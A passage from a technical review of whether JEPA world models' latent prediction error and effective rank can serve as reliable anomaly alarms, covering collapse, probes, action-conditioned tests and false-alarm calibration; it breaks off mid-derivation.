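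Arputharaj and colleagues hypothesise that RankMe reliably detects collapse but does not capture quality, because it counts every direction with high variance, including those that don't help distinguish classes. Their data support the part about quality, since accuracy covered nearly the whole range even among models whose RankMe was close to its maximum for their width.

Public pretrained models are rarely collapsed, so tests on them mostly don't show whether effective rank tracks performance when a model collapses. Other evidence is mixed. Among models that failed without a regulariser, effective rank was low in Zhang and colleagues' robot models but high in Sun and colleagues' LeWorldModels.

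### Rank as an alarm during training

Width, architecture and training method all shift the rank without a matching change in performance, but they stay fixed within a single training run. Rank should therefore work better for tracking one model over time than for comparing models, though researchers have tested it less often for tracking.

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from audio. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations*, trained masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a recording. They varied the amount of data from 55 to 277,000 hours, the number of training steps from 2,000 to 746,000, and the size and shape of the network. For each checkpoint, they compared RankMe with the average score $Q$ on 16 classification tasks, and fitted

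$$Q(R) = Q_\infty - \left(\frac{R_C}{R}\right)^{\alpha_R},$$

where $R$ is RankMe, $Q_\infty$ is the best achievable score, and $R_C$ and $\alpha_R$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises with rank, but each further increase in rank helps less.

Much of this pattern could again reflect width, as the embeddings had between 128 and 1,536 coordinates. More training and more data could also raise both quantities without one depending on the other. But the relationship also held when Deng and colleagues varied only the share of the recording that they hid, and width cannot explain that result. Their models reconstruct their input, so their training does not favor collapse the way a JEPA's does.

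#### When damage raises the rank

A falling rank is the usual sign of trouble, and in Sun and colleagues' INTACT run the encoder's rank fell along with control success. Wang shows that rank can also rise when a model is damaged. He trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps on the same eight examples, and its next-word prediction loss on held-out text was 75% higher than in a healthy run.

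The damaged model looked healthier by every version of the rank. Its effective rank was 329, against 175 for the healthy model, and its centred RankMe was 878 against 813. The result was the same in all three repetitions. The variance along the strongest direction fell while the total variance grew, so the embeddings spread out as the model got worse. Damage from too high a learning rate lowered the centred RankMe instead.

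Wang then built an alarm that reacts to movement in either direction. It tracks five measures, including RankMe and the effective rank, and keeps a running total of each one's deviations from healthy behaviour. It ignores the first half of a standard deviation at each measurement, so a measure that stays 1.5 standard deviations above its normal value adds 1 to its total each time. The alarm goes off when any total passes its threshold.

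To test whether it gives early warning, he trained three healthy models for 300 steps and continued each in four ways: normally, with too high a learning rate, on the eight repeated examples, and on mathematics problems. He measured every 10 steps and set each model's thresholds using only the healthy continuations of the other two.

The rank alarm detected the damage in all nine harmful continuations within 10 to 60 steps. An alarm that reacted only to a fall in RankMe missed the repeated examples every time. But a simple threshold on the held-out loss was faster than the rank alarm in six of the nine cases, equally fast in two, and slower by a single measurement in one.

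The alarm also went off in all three healthy continuations, after 60, 450 and 460 steps. Healthy runs differed from one another more than each varied over time, so a threshold set on two of them did not fit the third. Measuring change from each run's own starting point removed only one of the three false alarms. Wang concludes that the spectrum helps to diagnose the kind of damage but doesn't warn of it earlier than the loss does.

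That comparison does not carry over directly to JEPAs. A language model's loss is a good measure of performance because the next word comes from the text, so training can't change it. But a JEPA's held-out error can fall while the model collapses. Rank may therefore add more information for a JEPA than it did for Qwen, though it would be fairer to compare rank with a probe for a known quantity than with the loss.

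#### When the rank moves late

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* compares an image JEPA trained on 100,000 photographs with a text JEPA trained on 100,000 sentences. The text model has a harder task because many different words can fill the same gap. A predictor with a squared-error loss minimizes that loss by predicting the average of those words' embeddings, which may not correspond to any sensible word.

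The earliest sign of trouble was a low estimate of how much information the visible part of a sentence gives about the embedding of the hidden part. It never exceeded 0.35 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although the method can measure up to about 7.6 nats. In the image model, the estimate rose steadily.

Another sign was the variance among the embeddings of different plausible fillings, which at training step 9,340 was about twice as large in the text model as in the image model. However, this gap appeared only after about step 7,000.

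The effective rank on held-out text stayed near 4.66 from about step 2,000 until step 9,340. It then jumped at the same moment as the held-out loss, and only later collapsed. So the rank gave no earlier warning than the loss, and it first rose, which people usually take to be a good sign.

The level of the effective rank also would not have shown which model to trust. The healthy image model settled at 4.7 to 4.85 out of 1,280 coordinates, almost the same as the text model before it failed.

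The text model showed the same order of events with five different random samples of sentences. But the training schedule was chosen to slow the collapse enough to measure it, and the model collapsed sooner under other schedules. The delays of thousands of steps are therefore not a guide to how much time an operator would have.

Overall, the evidence favours using effective rank to flag possible problems within one run over using it to compare models. A clear rise or fall from its level when the run was known to work is a good reason to test the model directly. A steady rank doesn't justify skipping the test, because a model can fail while its rank stays high, as Zhang and colleagues' robot models did with SIGReg.

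### Scores other than detection

Almost all of these studies measured performance on classification, text prediction, or control. To do well on such tasks, an embedding may have to discard information that a surprise signal depends on. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, the weak directions added nothing to accuracy but detected anomalies better than the strong ones.

The conflict is especially clear with intrinsic dimension. In the two-ball scene, an encoder that records only the white ball's position produces embeddings with an intrinsic dimension of 2, while one that records both balls' positions produces embeddings with an intrinsic dimension of 4. If a lower value were better, as it was for the 260 classifiers, the encoder that ignores the red ball would rank higher.

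Few studies directly test whether effective rank tracks anomaly detection performance. The closest to a controlled test is in *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026), which studies how to find the anomalous data streams in a group with correlated noise. The experiment varies the noise correlation matrix from the identity, where every stream has independent noise, to a rank-one matrix, where all the noise lies along a single direction. Detection stayed accurate while the effective rank of this matrix was above a moderate threshold. Below it, the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, dropped sharply.

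This shows that rank can have a threshold effect on detection, but the matrix is synthetic and describes noise, not learned embeddings. The equivalent for a JEPA would be the spectrum of its prediction errors, not of its embeddings.

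## Does latent prediction error flag anomalies when the model has not collapsed?

Several research groups have tested the surprise signal by showing impossible events to working models. The embeddings of these models varied, and probes could read useful quantities from them. Early results were encouraging, but later tests with stricter controls found that prediction error can be higher for a normal event than for an impossible one.

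### Teleports, colour changes and impossible events

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on three versions of each episode in TwoRoom, PushT and Cube. One version was unaltered, in another an object abruptly changed colour midway, and in the third one or more objects jumped to a random position. Surprise stayed low in the unaltered episodes and spiked when objects jumped, and this rise was statistically significant in all three tasks. Colour changes produced a smaller rise that was not significant.

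The other main favourable result is from Garrido and colleagues, who reported that V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys. Both tests use matched clips, whereas an alarm has to compare a single clip's score with a threshold, so an operator can't use these results to estimate how many false alarms there will be.

### Training on two actions from one state

LeWorldModel's training data contain only one action for each recorded situation, so the predictor can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. To address this, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, reset the simulator to a recorded state, ran two different actions from it, and trained the predictor to match the difference between the embeddings of the two outcomes. They also trained a small network to recover the previous embedding from the next one, so that the encoder keeps different starting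 states apart. They call the resulting model Fork-JEPA.

They then repeated the teleport and colour tests on both models, with 100 events per task. The table gives the average errors, with their ratios in the last three columns.

| Task and model | Normal | Colour change | Teleport | Teleport ÷ colour | Colour ÷ normal | Teleport ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 0.0686 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 1.3 | 23 | 30 |
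| TwoRoom, Fork-JEPA | 0.0072 | 0.43 | 3.20 | 7.5 | 59 | 444 |
| PushT, LeWorldModel | 0.0096 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.5 | 80 | 202 |
| PushT, Fork-JEPA | 0.0086 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 3.4 | 68 | 232 |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 0.0043 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.9 | 139 | 261 |
| Cube, Fork-JEPA | 0.0029 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 3.0 | 100 | 300 |

Fork-JEPA separated teleports from colour changes better on every task, most clearly on TwoRoom. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a predictor that has learned the possible effects of actions also detects changes that actions could not cause.

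On TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose almost as much after a colour change as after a teleport. This may still be consistent with the earlier test, because a large average increase may not be statistically significant if episodes differ widely. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that LeWorldModel is insensitive to colour.

### Why a large ratio can mislead

The ratio of error on anomalies to error on normal frames can be a misleading way to judge a detector. LeWorldModel's ratio is highest on Cube, at 261, and lowest on TwoRoom, at 30, but its error on teleports is smallest on Cube. The Cube ratio is high only because the error on normal frames there is close to zero.

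The same effect explains most of Fork-JEPA's ratio of 444 on TwoRoom, which is about 15 times LeWorldModel's. Fork-JEPA's error on teleports was only 1.5 times LeWorldModel's, but its normal error was 9.5 times lower. A lower normal error is an improvement if it makes anomalies easier to separate from normal frames. The averages can't show whether it does, because they leave out how much the normal error varies.

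Suppose a robot's normal error is 0.001 in 99% of frames and 0.2 in the 1% of frames where the gripper touches something. The average is about 0.003. An anomaly with an error of 0.15 would be 50 times the average, yet every contact frame would score higher. Any threshold low enough to catch the anomaly would also flag 1% of normal frames, an average of one every ten seconds at ten frames per second.

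The ratio of anomalous to normal error also hides collapse. In Min and colleagues' collapsed models, the normal error was around 0.000002, so an anomaly with an error of only 0.0002 would have a ratio of 100.

The choice of denominator can reverse which model appears more sensitive to colour. On TwoRoom, Fork-JEPA responds much less to a colour change than LeWorldModel does relative to its response to teleports, but more relative to its normal error (59 times, against 23 for LeWorldModel). An alarm set at 20 times the normal error would go off for the colour change in both models.

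### The falling sphere

The most informative test so far separates whether an event is physically possible from how the objects in it move. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a sphere falling towards a small platform. The platform is solid in half the scenes and has a gap in the middle in the other half. The sphere either stops at the height of the platform or falls past it to a lower platform.

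The sphere can stop on a solid platform or fall through a gap, but it cannot fall through a solid platform or stop over a gap. Each movement is the same in both settings, so a score that measures physical surprise should be higher for falling when the platform is solid and for stopping when there is a gap.

Hristov and colleagues made 256 configurations by varying the sphere's size, starting position and colour, and the camera's position. Each configuration had the four combinations of platform and outcome, and each combination had three versions: the original colours, a hue shift throughout the clip, and a hue shift that began partway through. This gave 3,072 four-second clips. The largest version of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, received the first second of each clip and predicted the embeddings of the remaining three seconds.

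Stopping had the higher average error in both settings. On the solid platform, the impossible outcome scored 0.0067 lower than the possible one. Over the gap, it scored 0.0069 higher. Let $t$ be the amount that stopping adds to the error, and let $v$ be the amount that breaking the laws of physics adds. If the two effects simply add up, then

$$v - t = -0.0067, \qquad v + t = 0.0069,$$

so $t$ is 0.0068 and $v$ is about 0.0001. Nearly all of the difference came from how the sphere moved, and almost none from whether the movement was possible.

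#### One threshold for both settings

Hristov and colleagues then chose a single threshold on 24 separate configurations and applied it to the 256 new ones. The table gives the results for the original colours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of normal clips that the detector passes and the share of impossible clips that it flags. Guessing gives 50% for both balanced accuracy and AUROC.

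| Setting | Normal clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 8.3 |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 88.2 |
| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 49.9 |

The model had not completely collapsed, even though its overall AUROC was 49.9, because a collapsed model would also score near 50 in each separate setting. On the solid platform, the surprise score ranked the clips mostly in the wrong order, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 91.7. But an operator could reverse it only after working out which setting the camera was looking at. The operator would then already need to know that a solid platform stops a sphere, which is what the score was supposed to detect.

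Even with the good result over the gap, latent prediction error would make a poor alarm. If a camera produced one such clip every four seconds, the alarm would flag about 340 of the 900 clips in an hour when nothing unusual happened. If one clip in a thousand showed an impossible event, fewer than 0.3% of the alarms would be real.

Keeping the hue shift on throughout the clip barely changed the results. The test used only one type of simulated scene and one model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The test still refutes the general claim that latent error rises when physics is violated, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks physical knowledge. Hristov and colleagues did not establish why stopping has a higher error.

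### Still frames

Hristov and colleagues tested whether a frozen video gets a low surprise score, as one might expect given that it contains no events. They used a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and 192 videos from Physion++, a set of simulated scenes in which objects collide, topple or get pushed by water. They cut the videos into 5,177 windows of 16 frames and made three still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame.

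The still versions had a higher average error than the real videos, by 0.028. This gap was about four times the differences in the falling-sphere test, although the two experiments used different model versions and different scores. In the average video, about 84% of the windows scored no higher than their still versions.

Changing the hue or brightness throughout a window lowered the error by about 0.003 in each case. When the change appeared only in the last four frames, which the model had to predict, the results were too uncertain to show whether the error rose or fell. So even an abrupt change did not reliably raise the error.

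In this experiment, the software encodes all 16 frames together before it hides the last four, so information about the hidden frames can leak into the predictor's input. The falling-sphere test avoids this weakness. Repeated frames are also rare in real footage, so a high error on them may be reasonable. An operator would still have a problem, because a frozen camera feed and a dramatic event could raise the score in the same way.

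### Colour and actions

Hristov and colleagues also tested three models that take actions as input: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM use DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Its weights stay frozen, so training the predictor cannot make the encoder collapse.

For each of 256 PushT episodes, the test compared the simulated and rendered result of an action with each model's predictions for that action and for the opposite one. All three models had a higher error with the opposite action, so all three use the actions they receive.

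The effect was much larger in LeWorldModel than in DINO-WM. At three quarters of full action strength, replacing the correct action with the opposite one raised LeWorldModel's error from 0.008 to 0.254, but raised DINO-WM's only from 0.219 to 0.222. DINO-WM's error on a scene where nothing moved was 0.062, so ordinary movement added about 50 times as much error as the wrong action did. Shifting the hue of the still scene by 60 degrees added 0.050, about 16 times as much as the wrong action.

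A threshold on DINO-WM's raw score would therefore mostly detect movement. Subtracting a baseline for similar movement would help, but an operator would need to estimate a separate baseline for every kind of normal movement.

LeWorldModel was sensitive to particular colours as well as to actions. In PushT, where the agent is blue and the block is grey, Hristov and colleagues recoloured the block either in the agent's blue or in an orange that changed the pixels by the same amount. When they recoloured the block only in the frame to be predicted, blue produced the higher error in 233 of 256 episodes. The predictor's output was the same for both colours, so the difference came entirely from the encoder. The encoder may treat blue differently because it identifies the agent, but the experiment did not test that.

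### The six checks

Hristov and colleagues organise their experiments as six checks for anyone who wants to interpret prediction error as physical surprise. The table gives each check's comparison and main result.

| Check | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Train a linear classifier on frozen embeddings to separate possible from impossible events, then test it on new scenes | 57.9% correct for V-JEPA 2, against 50% by chance |
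| Geometry | Compare how far, and in which directions, changes of appearance and of physics move the embeddings | In V-JEPA 2, the shift caused by a hue change fell from 57% of the distance between unrelated videos in the first layer to 8% in the last |
| Action | Keep the outcome fixed and compare the error for correct and wrong actions | Wrong actions raised the error in all three models |
| Appearance and still content | Change the colours or repeat one frame without changing the physics | The error changed, sometimes by more than it did for a wrong action |
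| Physical validity | Compare possible and impossible events separately in each setting | The order reversed between the solid platform and the gap |
| Calibration | Fix a threshold on separate data and count false alarms and misses on new scenes | 53.9% balanced accuracy |

No model went through all six tests. The last two matter most for an alarm because they measure alarm decisions. A model can pass the first three and still fail the last two.

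The readout result is weaker than it first looks. It comes from IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark that pairs possible and impossible events in more complex simulated scenes than those of IntPhys. The 57.9% covers both the original clips and versions with altered colours and brightness. On the original clips alone, the figure was 54.8%, and the advantage over a classifier that used only simple pixel statistics was within the margin of error. The embeddings had not collapsed, since the same kind of classifier applied to them was 97.7% accurate at identifying which alteration a clip had undergone, against 25% by chance.

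Hristov and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of the embeddings predicts the size of the surprise signal, measured as the difference in error between impossible and possible falling-sphere clips. A simple formula based on the experimental conditions and basic visual statistics explained about 77.1% of the variation in this difference. Adding the distances between the clips' embeddings raised this to 77.4%, a gain indistinguishable from zero. The study didn't test effective rank, but even these distances, which are much more specific to an event than a rank computed over a whole dataset, added almost nothing.

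### Where the surprise occurs

A score averaged over a whole clip can flag the right clip because of prediction errors unrelated to the violation. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the usual average with the error in only the patches where the violation is visible. They identified these patches by finding where the relevant object's outline differs between the possible and impossible clips.

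Averaging error over all patches can hide a correct local response because the violation usually covers a small region. Suppose a frame has 196 patches and the violation covers four of them. If the impossible clip has 0.05 more error than the possible clip in each of those four patches and 0.002 less in each of the other 192, its average error is about 0.001 lower. The model would get this pair wrong even though its error is higher where the violation occurs.

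Xu and Cai compared the two scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a benchmark covering five physical principles. They used a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by young children. Both scores were right on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. Only the local score was right on 24, and only the average was right on 19, so the scores disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs.

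That model did slightly worse than guessing by either score, so its disagreements alone are weak evidence. Models that seemed to succeed provide better evidence. A V-JEPA model trained on a smaller set of children's recordings got about 80% of the pairs for continuity (objects move along unbroken paths) right by the usual average, but only 54% when Xu and Cai looked only at the violation region. Most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the video. A much larger V-JEPA model trained on about two million varied videos did better by the local score (73%) than by the average (68%).

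Agreement between the two scores does not indicate understanding either. In the model trained on the children's video, they agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% partway through, and 89% at the end. Accuracy on this benchmark was still close to 50%.

Xu and Cai also note that V-JEPA models had limited success on IntPhys 2 in earlier evaluations. The contrast with the 98% on IntPhys suggests that good results in simple scenes may not carry over to scenes where the camera and background move more, as they do in most real footage.

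An operator can't use the local score directly, because it needs a matching normal clip to locate the violation. But any model that predicts patch embeddings can give a map of the error across patches, which can show whether an alarm came from the forklift or from a flickering light.

### Lost information and misdirected error

The remedy for these failures depends on their cause. If the encoder has discarded the event, as the lazy encoder did with the red ball, no change to the score can recover it. If the embedding still records the event, the problem is in the predictor, the way the score combines errors, or the threshold.

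Cube is a clear example of the second kind. Maes and colleagues ran their teleport test on PLDM and DINO-WM as well as on LeWorldModel. DINO-WM's surprise did not rise significantly when the cube jumped to a random place, and PLDM's rise was weak and inconsistent. Yet linear probes could read the cube's position from all three models' embeddings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.991 for DINO-WM, 0.985 for PLDM and 0.997 for LeWorldModel. Averaging may partly explain DINO-WM's result. The model encodes a frame as about 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel does, and a small cube affects only a few of them.

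The falling sphere mostly belongs in the same category. The score distinguished stopping from falling very reliably, so the embeddings must have encoded the movement. The test does not show whether the model failed to connect the movement with the platform or made the connection in a form that did not affect the error.

Wu and colleagues located the fault more precisely by probing the embeddings of real outcomes and the predicted embeddings separately. For two actions from the same state, they tested whether a linear probe could recover the physical difference between the outcomes. On TwoRoom, the probe explained 47% of the variation when it used LeWorldModel's embeddings of the real outcomes, but did worse than a constant guess when it used the predicted embeddings. The encoder had kept a good part of the information, but the predictor failed to reproduce it.

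On PushT and Cube, even the embeddings of real outcomes gave only 6% and 1%, although position probes on single frames explained over 95%. So an encoder can record where things are and still make the effect of an action hard to read. Because the probe was linear, it is unclear whether information about the action's effect is missing or stored nonlinearly.

Wu and colleagues then froze LeWorldModel's encoder and retrained only the predictor. Adding the paired actions raised the share that the probe could explain on TwoRoom from 1% to 21%. With DINOv2 as the frozen encoder, it rose from 26% to 71%. The embeddings of real frames, and therefore their effective rank, did not change. These runs measured action effects and planning, not detection, but they show that a predictor can get substantially better or worse without any change in the spectrum of the embeddings it predicts.

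## How can one test that a surprise signal still carries information?

The most direct way to test a surprise signal is to stage an event and see whether the alarm goes off. Testing the encoder, predictor, score and threshold separately takes less work and shows which one to repair if the alarm doesn't go off.

### Probes for named variables

To check whether the encoder keeps a variable, an operator records the variable's true value for a few thousand frames, fits a probe to predict it from the frozen embeddings of some recordings, and measures $R^2$ on the others. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

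Training and test frames should come from different recordings, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe can score well by matching a test frame to its neighbour. The probed variable also has to vary independently of the rest of the scene. If forklifts enter the pedestrian lane only at night, a probe that seems to predict the forklift's position may be relying on the lighting.

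It helps to fit both a linear probe and a small neural network. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, did this for the agent's position, using 80% of 4,000 frames for fitting and the rest for testing. The linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.9977 and the network 0.9994, so the linear probe missed almost nothing. When both fail, as they did for the red ball in the two-ball scene, the variable is probably absent from the latent.

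*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) compared probes with effective rank. Its model's embedding is a density matrix, a table of numbers that physicists use to describe a mixture of possible states. Radha and Goktas trained this model and four encoders of more conventional design on a simulated spring system whose velocity the models could not observe. They then probed the embeddings for that velocity on trajectories not used to fit the probe.

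| Encoder | Probe $R^2$, mean and spread over five runs |
|---|---|
| UWM-JEPA | 0.901 ± 0.032 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.894 ± 0.021 |
| Orthogonal network | 0.246 ± 0.144 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.193 ± 0.293 |
| MLP (plain feed-forward network) | 0.018 ± 0.032 |

In a separate collapse test, a run counted as failed if its $R^2$ was below 0.05 or its effective rank was below 2. The GRU failed mainly because of low rank. The MLP's rank was not low, but its $R^2$ was close to zero, so checking effective rank alone would have missed the failure. The training loss would not have helped either. Penalties like VICReg's level off near their targets, so healthy and collapsed runs can have almost the same loss curve.

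A near-zero $R^2$ shows only that the probe can't recover the variable it was tested on. The embedding may still encode many others, so Radha and Goktas overstate the case when they treat a near-zero $R^2$ as direct evidence of collapse. A high $R^2$ is also limited, because it covers only the variables someone thought to label.

### A readable variable that barely moves the score

Probes are good at identifying a collapsed model but poor at ranking models that work. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), probing a PushT model without SIGReg for the scene's state gave an $R^2$ of −6.14. Four models that had not collapsed all had an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, yet their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%.

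In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) examined a LeWorldModel trained on TwoRoom. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but the distance between two embeddings correlated at only 0.43 with the distance between the corresponding positions.

| Distance between positions | Mean distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
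| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

If the predictor is accurate, the surprise score for a teleport is roughly the distance between the embeddings of the expected and actual positions. Large jumps would therefore all score high, which is good for detection, but a jump of 70 units would score almost the same as one of 200. Planning suffers more because it depends on embedding distances shrinking as the agent gets closer to the goal.

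The checkpoint in the table had an effective rank of 67.8 out of 192. Another checkpoint had an effective rank of 18.6, yet its embedding distances followed true distances better (a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.45), and it reached distant goals in 66% of trials instead of 26%. Singh suggests that the extra directions encode things unrelated to position and dilute the distance. Each checkpoint came from a single training run, and several other settings differed between them, so effective rank may not explain these differences.

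To fix this, Singh decoded positions from the embeddings and measured the distance between the positions. An alarm could likewise decode the variables that matter most from the predicted and observed embeddings, and use the distance between the decoded values as a second score. The decoder must then work on predicted embeddings as well as real ones. Singh fitted a small decoder network to real frames, and its error was 3% higher on predicted embeddings than on real ones in one checkpoint and 74% higher in another, whose predictor was less accurate. Fitting the network to both kinds of embedding reduced the 74% to 11%.

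Radha and Goktas's two best encoders show why probing the predictions matters. A probe read their embeddings about equally well, but one step ahead its $R^2$ fell by 0.02 on UWM-JEPA's forecasts and by 0.41 on the LSTM's. At five steps, the horizon used in training, it fell by 0.09 for UWM-JEPA and 0.01 for the LSTM. The probe should therefore use the same forecast horizon as the alarm.

### Restoring one state and changing what follows

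A model can predict recorded data well without learning what actions do. If a robot's operator brakes whenever a warning lamp lights up, a model could predict the stop from the lamp and ignore the brake, and its error on the recordings would be just as low. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes this problem and, like Fork-JEPA, runs two actions from the same simulator state. In Do-JEPA, one of the two is a null action. Both runs also have the same history and random noise, so any difference between their outcomes comes from the action.

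Min and colleagues turned the same idea into a test for finished models. They restore the complete simulator state, including hidden velocities and contacts, and run $K$ different action sequences from it. Each one gives a predicted embedding $p_j$ and the embedding $z_j$ of the real outcome. With $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ as the averages over the sequences, the mean squared error splits exactly:

$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2 .$$

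This follows from writing each error $e_j=p_j-z_j$ as the average error $\bar e$ plus a deviation from it. Squaring the errors gives cross terms that sum to zero because the deviations do. The first part on the right is the error common to all the actions, and the second is the error in the differences between them.

For example, suppose moving an arm left or right produces the embeddings $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. A predictor that ignores the action and always outputs $(0,0)$ has a shared error of 0 and an action-dependent error of 1. A predictor that outputs $(-1,3)$ and $(1,3)$ has a shared error of 9 and an action-dependent error of 0. The first predictor has the lower total error, although only the second has learned what the action does.

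Dividing the action-dependent part by the average size of the true differences, $\frac1K\sum_j\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2$, gives a score $Q$ that is 0 for a perfect predictor and 1 for one that ignores the action. Min and colleagues show that

$$Q=(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2,$$

where $g$ is the size of the predicted differences relative to the true ones, and $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of differences. On TwoRoom, PLDM had a $Q$ of 0.07. DINO-WM separated the actions by about the right amount ($g=1.05$) but in the wrong directions ($c=0.29$), so its $Q$ was 1.50, worse than ignoring the action altogether. It isn't enough to check that the predictions differ.

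A falling $Q$ can also mislead, because $Q$ can fall without any improvement in direction. DINO-WM's $Q$, for example, would drop to 0.92 if its predicted differences shrank until $g=c$. Something similar happened when Min and colleagues fine-tuned LeWorldModel's predictor on PushT. Twenty steps ahead, $g$ fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear improvement in direction.

The same test can separate faults in the predictor from faults in the encoder or distance measure. Min and colleagues ranked 300 action sequences by how close their final embeddings were to the goal's, then compared this ranking with the physical outcomes. On Reacher, the correlation was 0.46 with LeWorldModel's predicted embeddings and 0.98 with embeddings of the real outcomes, so the error came from the predictor. On Cube, the correlation was near zero in both cases, so a better predictor would not have helped.

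These failures can occur in a model whose embeddings are well spread overall. *PhyLatent* (2026) measures how often different actions from the same state lead to different physical outcomes but the model's predictions for them are indistinguishable. On Cube, extra training terms reduced this rate from 14.5% to 7.7%, and planning success rose from 69.7% to 81.7%.

An easier check, which needs no simulator, is to feed the predictor different actions from the same frame and divide the spread of its predictions by the usual change in the embedding. This ratio was 0.67 for the working PushT model in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* and 0.0004 for a collapsed model. The check can show that a predictor ignores its actions, but not whether it uses them correctly.

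#### Changing the event instead of the action

A fixed camera takes no actions, but an operator can edit a recording so that two versions are identical up to some moment and then differ. In one version the aisle stays empty, and in the other a forklift appears in the pedestrian lane. The forecast $p$ is the same for both versions. If $z$ is the embedding of the normal continuation and $z'$ that of the event, the scores differ by

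$$\lVert z'-p\rVert^2-\lVert z-p\rVert^2=\lVert z'-z\rVert^2-2\,(z'-z)^\top(p-z).$$

The first term on the right measures how far the event moves the embedding. The second depends on whether it moves the embedding towards the forecast. For example, if the embedding has one coordinate, with the forecast at 0, the normal continuation at 2 and the event at 1, the event scores 1 and the normal continuation scores 4. The embeddings differ clearly, but the event gets the lower surprise score, much as it did with V-JEPA 2 for the sphere on the solid platform.

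Editing can leave visible seams that raise the error by themselves. To measure how much of the rise comes from the editing, the operator can make a third version with a patch of ordinary floor pasted in the same place.

### Injected anomalies and a fixed threshold

Edited or staged events also provide the final test, because the tester knows which clips contain an anomaly and can count the alarm's mistakes. The threshold must be set on separate data. Otherwise the tester could eliminate misses by lowering it until every clip triggers the alarm. Hristov and colleagues ruled out adjusting the threshold, reversing the score or using a different threshold for each setting after seeing the final clips.

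Suppose the alarm misses a share $p$ of anomalies of some kind. The probability of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. The table also gives the corresponding limits when the alarm misses a few.

| Trials | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
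|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

The trials have to be independent. If a tester cuts 300 clips from 20 recordings and detection depends only on the recording, the test amounts to 20 trials, and the limit is 14%. Hristov and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole configurations rather than single clips when they calculated their uncertainty.

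The limit also covers only the kinds of anomaly in the test. With ten kinds and 30 trials of each, a perfect result puts an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate for that mixture, but a weaker limit of 9.5% for any one kind. The test gives no limit for a spanner on the conveyor belt if no trial included one. The size of the anomaly also matters, since an alarm that catches every jump across the room may miss a short one.

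The same formula applies to false alarms, but the requirements are much stricter. If a camera produces a clip every four seconds, 300 normal clips without an alarm are compatible with nine false alarms an hour. To show that there is at most one a day, the operator needs 64,800 independent normal clips without an alarm, or three days of footage. Consecutive clips resemble each other, so they are not independent, and the operator needs more than three days.

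A larger average gap between perturbed and normal surprise scores does not always mean more accurate detection. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* injects teleports and lighting changes into outdoor robot footage. On held-out data from the training site, two models had the same detection accuracy of 78.7%, although the average gap was 0.067 for one and 0.120 for the other.

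Other scores are also worth testing on the same clips. *GURU* (2026) applied a JEPA to operating data from a reactor with injected disturbances and compared four scores based on one encoder, including latent prediction error. The distance between each embedding and its nearest neighbours in a reference set gave the best balance between catching disturbances and not flagging normal data. If such a score catches an event that the surprise score misses, the encoder has kept information about the event and the problem is in the prediction error.

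### A certificate against constant collapse

All the tests so far are empirical, but there is a proof for one kind of collapse. *A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs* (Zhang, Peng and Zhang, 2026) studies variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an input into a code and reconstruct the input from it. Sometimes the reconstruction network learns to ignore the code, which then stops depending on the input.

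The test uses a fixed "teacher" that assigns each input $x$ a list of probabilities $T_x$ over $K$ groups. A "student" network receives only the code and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Its loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they are identical.

If the code is the same for every input, the student must output the same list $\alpha$ every time. Writing $\bar T$ for the average of the teacher's lists, its loss is

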